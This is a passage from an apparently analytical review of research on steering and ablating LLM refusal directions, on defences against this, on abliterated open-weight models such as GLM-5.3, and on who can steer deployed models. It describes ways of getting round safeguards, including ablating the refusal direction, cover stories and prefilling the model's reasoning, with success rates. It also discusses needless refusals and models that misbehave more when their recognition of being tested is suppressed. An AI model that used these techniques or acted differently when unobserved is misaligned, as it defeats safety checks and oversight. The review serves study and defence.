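| Llama-3 8B, more refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3 8B, latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
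| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 7B, more refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% |

The rows for more refusal training use the same data as ReFAT but don't modify the activations. In Llama-3 this training hardly changed the results, so ReFAT's gains there come from removing the direction rather than from the extra examples. The third model, Mistral 7B, also improved a lot, with GCG's success rate falling from 63.5% to 16.6%.

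However, resistance to ablation and resistance to prompts did not improve by similar amounts. Latent adversarial training cut GCG's success rate by two thirds but barely affected ablation's. Another defence, which perturbs the vectors for the input tokens, did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG (11.8%), but ablation still succeeded 36.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% for ReFAT. When Muhamed and colleagues later tested a Llama 3 8B model with ReFAT, GCG worked about as well as on the undefended model. The two groups may have trained the model or run GCG differently, but ReFAT's gain against GCG is clearly less certain than its gain against ablation.

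ReFAT's measured side effects are small. Llama-3's MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 65.2%, and its rate of answering harmless requests that sound dangerous stayed near 97%. I trust the second figure less because it comes from judge models built to assess whether a reply is safe, and these can miss needless refusals, which are safe. When Nguyen and colleagues compared refusal training methods on the same base models, a safety judge found no needless refusals in a Gemma model where phrase matching found 36%. This problem might also explain why Yu and colleagues report 98% compliance with harmless requests for the model with latent adversarial training, while Muhamed and colleagues found a far lower rate for what was probably the same model.

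### Varied refusals and stable rank

In the sample outputs that Yu and colleagues print, ReFAT changed where the refusal comes in the reply. With the refusal direction removed, the ReFAT-trained Llama-3 still opened in a breezy tone, as if about to comply, and then declined. A reply's opening words may be what concentrates refusal in one direction, as Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, a study of the 1-billion-parameter chat model OLMo 2.

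When a model trains on a refusal that begins with "I", the error at that first token pushes the final activation towards the output vector for "I". If most refusals in the data begin with the same word, most harmful requests get nearly the same push, whatever they are about. Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank. Put the shift that each harmful request produces in its own row of a matrix M. Then

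stable rank = (sum of the squares of all entries in M) / (largest sum of squares that any single direction captures)

Suppose two harmful requests each shift the activations by (4, 0). The squared components add up to 32, all of it along the first axis, so the stable rank is 1. If the shifts are instead (4, 0) and (0, 4), the total is still 32, but no direction accounts for more than 16, so the stable rank is 2.

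In the first case, the mean shift is (4, 0), and ablating that direction removes both shifts entirely. In the second case, the mean shift is (2, 2), and ablating that direction leaves shifts of (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Each request keeps half of its original signal, which might be enough for a refusal.

The stable rank of the first words is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common one. It is 2 if half of all refusals begin with "I", and 5 if five first words are equally common. The stable rank of the model's internal shifts can differ from these values, and was only about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts on the datasets Labunets examined.

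In the main experiment, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Training continued until each copy refused about 60% of the questions, so that refusal rates were similar before ablation. In copies trained on more varied openings, the shifts had a higher stable rank and refusal fell less after ablation. An earlier test on harmful prompts, without fine-tuning, showed a similar pattern, but its conditions differed in their prompts as well as their openings.

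This defence is appealing because it only requires rewording the training data. But the attack removed just one vector, and in the two-request example above, an attacker who ablated both axes would remove everything. Labunets leaves attacks with several vectors for later work and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence. The experiments also don't test prompts designed to get around the new refusals. If the model didn't detect that a disguised request was harmful, it would not refuse, however its refusals were trained to begin.

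### Comparing training methods

Nguyen and colleagues did test steering and prompts on the same models. They trained three base models by imitating refusals, by imitating refusals preceded by written reasoning, and by the preference method ORPO. These are the rates of harmful replies to 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
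|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% |
| Imitation | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% |

ORPO did best on all three, although a summary in the paper's appendix credits the reasoning version with the strongest reduction.

It is harder to say which training method made refusal resist steering, because the researchers mostly steered towards refusal. They steered away from it in only two models, to reduce needless refusals. In Gemma with ORPO, needless refusals fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while harmful replies to 250 WildJailbreak prompts rose from 3.2% to 4.0%, a difference of two prompts. In Qwen3 with plain imitation, needless refusals fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, while harmful replies rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

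The model that withstood the prompts also withstood the steering better. I wouldn't conclude much from this, because the two models differ in both design and training, each result comes from a single run, and the same steering strength may be a bigger push in one model than in the other. The researchers also did not test ablation, the attack that most of the evidence on refusal steering concerns.

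Steering towards refusal gave different results. In Qwen3 trained with plain imitation, steering the best choice of layers cut harmful replies from 32.8% to 5.6%, but also cut the model's MMLU score by nearly half. In the version trained on reasoning, steering at the same strength only reduced harmful replies from 32.4% to 30.8%. The two models were almost equally vulnerable to WildJailbreak prompts, even though one was much easier to steer. The comparison is uninformative for Llama, because steering at moderate strength reduced its MMLU score to between 0% and 4%.

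The comparison does show that the training method affects the refusal direction. In all three models, each method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The two versions without reasoning had the most similar directions.

### Training on the activations of jailbroken requests

Another approach begins with jailbreaks and trains the model to process them as it would the plain request. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, took about 100 harmful requests, each paired with a rewritten version that works as a jailbreak. The texts of the two versions differ, but both end with the same few marker tokens, typically about six. Training minimises the squared distance, at those tokens and in every layer, between

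- the activations of the model in training on the jailbreak, and
- the activations of the original model on the plain request.

The target is therefore a state in which the original model usually refuses. The method needs no sample refusals or written reasoning, which saves a lot of computation on models that reason at length. For comparison, the researchers trained models on the same pairs to reproduce the original model's reply to the plain request, including its reasoning.

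They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter language model that learned by trial and error to write jailbreaks, and it had 40 attempts at each request. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Model | Trained on activations | Trained on replies | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 30% | 100% |
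| Phi-4 reasoning | 0% | 15% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14% | 36% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 57% | 88% |

These are the strongest results against prompts in any of the training studies here, because the attacker could adapt to the defence. But the attacker's starting examples came from the same rewriting method that supplied many of the jailbreaks in the defence's training data, so an attacker with a quite different approach might do better. When the researchers used the same training against prompt injection, where someone puts new instructions for the model in a document, an adaptive attacker still succeeded on 59% of tasks with Qwen3 8B. The training also lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points, and MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

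Shah and colleagues also asked whether the training had in effect installed a refusal direction. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's at the shared tokens and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. If this vector accounts for the defence, adding it to the original model should make that model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model should make that model comply with them.

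At the highest strength, adding the vector to the original Qwen3 8B made it refuse 100% of jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model cut refusals to 1%, from about 95% at low strengths. The original model also refused 21% of harmless prompts at that setting. Qwen3 1.7B showed the same reversal, but refused 56% of harmless prompts. The other three models gave only partial results. Phi-4 often returned empty replies, subtracting the vector did not remove Gemma's defence, and GPT-OSS gave usable results only when the researchers added the vector.

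In Qwen3 8B, steering with one vector overcame a defence that held against 40 adaptive prompts per request. An attacker would need activations from both the original and the trained model to compute that particular vector, but the result clearly shows that training can help against prompts without making refusal hard to steer away. The defence also held when the researchers replaced the trained models' reasoning with compliant reasoning written by the originals. All five models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models trained on replies followed that reasoning.

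### When training for something else weakens refusal

A developer might hope that a model that can detect steering can also resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injected vectors for concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms.

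Without any steering, the fine-tuned model complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, up from 1% before fine-tuning. When steered with a vector that encourages compliance, it complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original model at every strength tested. About 22 points of that gap existed without steering, so fine-tuning perhaps added 10 to 14 points of vulnerability to the vector.

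The result on factual questions was similar. The researchers steered five of the models towards specific wrong answers, and all five gave those answers more often after learning to detect steering. Part of the increase occurred because the original models produced more gibberish under strong steering than the trained models did, and gibberish doesn't count as the intended wrong answer.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that detection produces a report without correcting the computation that the vector disturbs, and that fine-tuning itself erodes safety training. The second explanation fits the 23% figure well, since no vector was present. Half of the training data was ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's other behaviour, but this did not protect refusal. Comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned for just as long on only ordinary instructions would show how much of the loss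 comes from learning detection. Either way, a developer who trains a model to handle steering has to measure its refusals again afterwards, including on plain requests.

### Steering as a defence

Developers can also leave the weights alone and steer towards refusal while the model runs. The obvious difficulty is that a fixed refusal vector makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, let the vector depend on the activation:

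h′ = h + λΔh

where λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix that they compute in two stages. First, they collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions in which these have essentially no component. Δ may respond only to those directions, so Δh is close to zero for a harmless prompt. Within that restriction, they then fit Δ so that Δh comes out close to the refusal vector r for harmful prompts.

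For example, suppose harmless activations all lie along the first axis, a harmful request has the activation (3, 4), and r = (1, 2). The matrix with rows (0, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) maps (3, 4) to (1, 2), which is the full push, and maps a harmless activation such as (5, 0) to (0, 0), which is no push.

Sheng and colleagues report that this induces refusal better than earlier steering defences across a wide range of jailbreaks and largely preserves the model's abilities. Their summary of the experiments doesn't mention an attacker who adapts to the defence. The design suggests that such an attacker would look for wording that moves a request's activation in among those of harmless requests, which some existing jailbreaks already do to a degree. In the example, a disguised request with the activation (3, 1) would get only a quarter of the push, and one at (3, 0) would get none.

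Success against existing jailbreaks can't rule that out. After Shah and colleagues trained Phi-4 on replies, it gave no harmful answers to a fixed set of jailbreaks, but the adaptive attacker got harmful answers to 15% of requests. Some of that difference comes from the attacker having 40 attempts instead of one, an advantage real attackers also have.

### More robust, or only moved?

Suppose training rotates a model's refusal signal from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The old refusal vector stops working completely, so the training would look very effective in a test that used only that vector. But an attacker could compute a new one with at most a few hundred prompts. This is a realistic worry, given how much refusal directions differed between the training methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared.

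A fair test therefore recomputes the direction on the trained model. Labunets did this for every copy, so a simple rotation of the direction can't explain why ablation got weaker in those copies. Refusal could still have spread over a few directions that an attacker could remove one after another. Muhamed and colleagues overcame much of RepBend's apparent resistance this way.

Spreading refusal out adds a little work for an attacker who has the weights. For an attacker who can only send text, it matters only if it changes whether some wording can suppress refusal or keep it from starting. Old jailbreaks may fail on a retrained model, as an old steering vector does, because the attacker found them on different weights. A developer who reruns last year's prompts could mistake that failure for robustness too.

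## Who can steer a deployed model?

Steering a model requires its weights or a service that edits its activations on request. People with that access can use steering itself as an attack. For everyone else, a steering experiment is at most a proxy for an attack they can carry out, such as sending a prompt that weakens refusal, and in some settings it isn't relevant.

### Downloadable weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can steer it. People usually make the change permanent by editing the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did, so that the model can no longer represent its refusal direction. This is popularly called abliteration. Once someone uploads the edited model, others can use it without knowing anything about activations.

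Many people have removed refusal from open models, including people well outside research labs. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. We can't tell from this figure how many were made compliant using a refusal direction, because "uncensored" can also describe a model that someone fine-tuned to comply. The figure also counts models rather than users, and several uploads may be versions of the same model.

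The best-documented recent case is GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company launched it on 14 August 2026 but says it held back the weights for two more weeks to finish safety testing and hardening. Modified versions were online within days of the weights' release.

Researchers at Anthropic, which sells access to its own closed Claude models, then tested how easily an attacker could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the results by method, with 50 attempts for each in a simulated setting:

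| Method | What the attacker must control | GLM-5.3 complied | Same method through Claude's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | The prompt | 64% | Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning | The prompt and the start of the output | 92% | Not possible |
| Removing refusal | The weights | 100% | Not possible |

The researchers also ran the edited model on standard collections of harmful requests. The original model had refused about 90% of them. *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the edited model refused 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. The edited model's scores on science questions did not fall.

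GLM-5.3 refused most plain requests, but a cover story often changed its answer. An attacker with the weights could also succeed without editing them, by writing the start of the model's reasoning, which worked in 46 of 50 attempts. Editing the weights to remove refusal worked in all 50, but the difference could be due to chance. The main advantage of the edit is convenience, since the attacker makes it once and it applies to every later request.

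Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400, on GLM-5.3, which runs only on data-centre hardware. Arditi and colleagues needed only a few dollars in 2024. Anthropic's researchers estimate that an experienced team would need about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. A criminal group could easily afford either sum, but at those prices most individuals would rather download someone else's edited copy.

### A commercial service and the dispute over it

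Customers no longer need a model's weights to use a version with safeguards stripped out. On 31 August 2026, a startup in Palo Alto launched a version of GLM-5.3 with many of its safeguards removed, and advertised it for offensive security work that other models refuse (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Gizmodo). The company runs the model itself and sells access instead of offering the weights for download, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Its customers therefore have only black-box access, but someone with white-box access has already removed the model's refusal behavior.

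The company argues that mainstream models refuse too much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it turned down harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. People who test their own systems for weaknesses need a model that will attack those systems. A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

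Critics accept that excessive refusal is a problem but object to this remedy. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in jailbroken versions of well-known models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was alarmed that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. At the time, the federal government's pre-release safety checks were voluntary and exempted open models.

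There is a similar dispute about free downloads. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these. In early October, Hugging Face removed an edited version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. The site left up another edited version from the same creator and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only the first.

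Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusal, says that the edit merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, points out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that distributing ready-made models to everyone goes much further. He also thinks such models could be used defensively to investigate vulnerabilities, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can recall a model after its release. Arditi admits to feeling torn and would like a middle ground between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions left.

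Arditi's middle way is attractive in principle, since a security tester needs a model that will discuss exploits but doesn't need one that will help with anything. Refusal steering isn't well suited to providing this, because a single direction tends to control refusal of many kinds of harmful request. Removing that direction to allow one subject usually removes refusal for the others too.

### How much steering adds to fine-tuning

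Arditi and colleagues judged that their method only "marginally lowers the bar" for attackers and does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusal.

For a capable attacker, that assessment still seems right. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks that training GLM-5.2 to say yes to any request "should be trivial". Saxe is more concerned that attackers can avoid monitoring. A closed model runs on the provider's servers, where the company may notice what an attacker is doing or reveal it later. With GLM-5.2, an attacker can work in private on eight high-end GPUs. This privacy comes from having the weights, regardless of how the attacker removes the model's refusals.

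A method easier than fine-tuning matters more to people who would not have managed to fine-tune a model themselves, and Nanda has since acknowledged the demand for such a method. But these people can also use a model that someone else has altered, and a fine-tuned copy would work just as well for them. The added risk therefore depends on how many altered models people would have made, and how soon, if fine-tuning had been the only way. Nobody seems to have measured this. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that demand exists, but not how much of it fine-tuning would have met.

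Even if steering only slightly increases the number of people who misuse open models, the added harm grows as the models become more capable. Suppose steering raises successful attacks from 100 to 105. If models improve until each attack does ten times the damage, those five extra attacks do as much harm as 50 would have done before. Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the risk from models at the time might be low but could soon become significant.

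Open models have since become much more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

There is less evidence of actual harm. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of an immediate wave. But a month is a short time to investigate an attack, and someone who runs the model privately leaves no provider records that could link an attack to it.

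### Removing the capability instead of training refusal

Refusal training leaves a model's harmful abilities intact, so anyone who removes the refusal can use them. A developer who plans to publish the weights can instead try to make the model less capable of harmful tasks.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Ablating a refusal direction cannot restore the lost points, because refusals did not cause the drop. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November, and by 11 November someone on Hugging Face was advertising an unrestricted version. Its users presumably get a model that is willing to help with hacking but somewhat worse at it, unless the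 uploader trained it further.

The reduction was small, however. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33% on the same test. Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher, and filtering cut that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. The filtered model is still far more useful to an attacker than Kimi K3.

The filtering may also have come too late in training to remove much. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably filtered only the later stages and left intact whatever the base model had learned about cyberattacks from its original training text. Someone could try to recover the lost ability by fine-tuning the model on material like what was filtered out. When Che and colleagues tampered with models that had unlearned hazardous biology, they recovered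 most of the lost accuracy. But fine-tuning needs suitable data and some expertise, so filtering is a bigger obstacle than refusal.

Filtering also hurts defenders. Fasano and colleagues note that the ability to find and exploit flaws helps people who protect systems, and filtering removes it for everyone. With refusal training, a developer can at least try to distinguish defenders from attackers, although the cover-story result for GLM-5.3 suggests that an attacker can easily claim to be a defender.

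### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can steer it just as someone who downloads an open model can. The thief also avoids everything the company placed around the model, including its system prompt, the separate filters on requests and replies, and account monitoring. Steering adds even less to an attacker's abilities here, because someone able to steal a leading model's weights could almost certainly fine-tune it too.

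A company therefore needs to know how much damage its model could do if it never refused, and evaluators can measure that without steering. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.3 with leading US models whose safeguards were off. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on one test of writing exploits, where the best US result was 100%, and 9.4% on another, where the best US result was 44.4%. Someone who stole the best US model could thus gain considerably more than someone who downloaded GLM-5.3.

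Such a test gives a better estimate of the risk from theft than a steering experiment. Even if steering failed to remove refusal from a closed model, the company couldn't assume that stolen weights would be safe, because the thief could use any other method. The company has to rely on security to keep the weights from being stolen, since more robust refusal would at best delay the thief.

### Hosted services with activation controls

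A company can keep its weights private and still let customers edit activations, for example by offering a list of features that they can strengthen or weaken. Customers could then use steering as an attack without any other white-box access, an option that chat users don't have. If the weights are already public, such a service mainly saves customers the cost of hardware, which is considerable for a model the size of GLM-5.3.

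Blocking the refusal direction and any feature with a suspicious label would not be enough, because random vectors and features with harmless labels can also weaken refusal. A safer design would limit how strongly customers can steer and check the replies with a separate model that they can't edit. Before offering a setting, the company can also test it with harmful requests, both plain and written as jailbreaks.

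A company that offers steering through a service can withdraw a control after discovering a problem, which it could not do if it had released the weights. It also sees what its customers ask for, so it can monitor attackers in the way Saxe describes. Steering through a service is therefore a more manageable risk than steering downloaded weights, even if the edit to the activations is identical.

Some services don't expose activations but let users write the beginning of the model's reply or reasoning. This gives users less control than access to activations would, but more than a prompt does. For GLM-5.3, control over the start of the reasoning raised compliance from 64% to 92%. When a company decides what its customers may change, control over the output text can matter nearly as much as control over activations.

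### Chat-only services

Someone who can only send text to a chat service cannot steer its model, so for this kind of attacker, steering experiments can only serve as a proxy for prompt attacks. They are a poor proxy unless evidence from prompts supports the comparison, because a model can be vulnerable to steering and still resist most prompt attacks, or the reverse.

The Anthropic tests show how access changes the conclusion. Fasano and colleagues write that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But outsiders could try only one of the three methods, the cover story, on Claude, because customers don't have the model's weights and Anthropic's API doesn't let them write the start of its reasoning. The tests fairly compare what outsiders can do to the two products. They are not evidence that Claude's refusal training would survive if someone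 removed its refusal direction, or that it is better in this respect than Z.ai's.

A chat service may also use separate models to screen requests and replies. A steering experiment on the main model leaves these out, so it may overstate what a user could obtain, even with a prompt that perfectly imitated the steering. To measure how well the service resists its users, a tester has to attack the whole service with text.

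### Developers who steer their own products

A developer may add a steering vector to a product to reduce needless refusals or to make the model reply in a certain format. Users then send prompts to a model that is already steered. Vectors chosen for harmless purposes can make jailbreaks more effective, so an attacker may benefit from the developer's steering.

Steering experiments apply directly to a chat-only model only when the developer deploys it with a steering vector. Researchers who add the same vector and then try jailbreaks are testing the model as users will meet it, so it doesn't matter that no prompt could produce the same activations. A developer should repeat the full set of prompt attacks after adding a vector or changing its strength, because tests on the unsteered model don't cover the steered one.

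### Steering as a safety test

Developers also steer models to test them before releasing them unsteered. For example, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that a model had recognised a test, which made some kinds of misaligned behaviour more common.

In this test, the steered model represents the same model in ordinary use, which users can reach by using the product. The usual objection that users cannot steer a hosted model therefore doesn't apply.

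It is hard to show that steering has changed little besides the model's recognition that it is being tested. If random vectors of the same length don't produce the same effect, general disturbance is an unlikely explanation, but the steering vector could still encode something else, such as a general tendency towards caution.

If bad behaviour doesn't increase when researchers use steering to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, the result is harder to interpret. The model may behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test, or it may still recognise the test through some other signal that the researchers did not suppress. A model that still writes that a scenario seems artificial evidently still has the suspicion. A lack of such remarks is weaker evidence that the suspicion is gone, because steering might stop the model from mentioning it while it still affects the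 model's behaviour.

The rate of unsafe behaviour under steering does not show how often a company's users will see it. Steering may push the model further than any real conversation would, and test scenarios usually encourage misbehaviour far more than everyday requests do. The test is better at revealing that an ordinary safety score depends on the model detecting that it is being watched. A developer who finds this can look for the same behaviour in records of real use, where no steering is needed.
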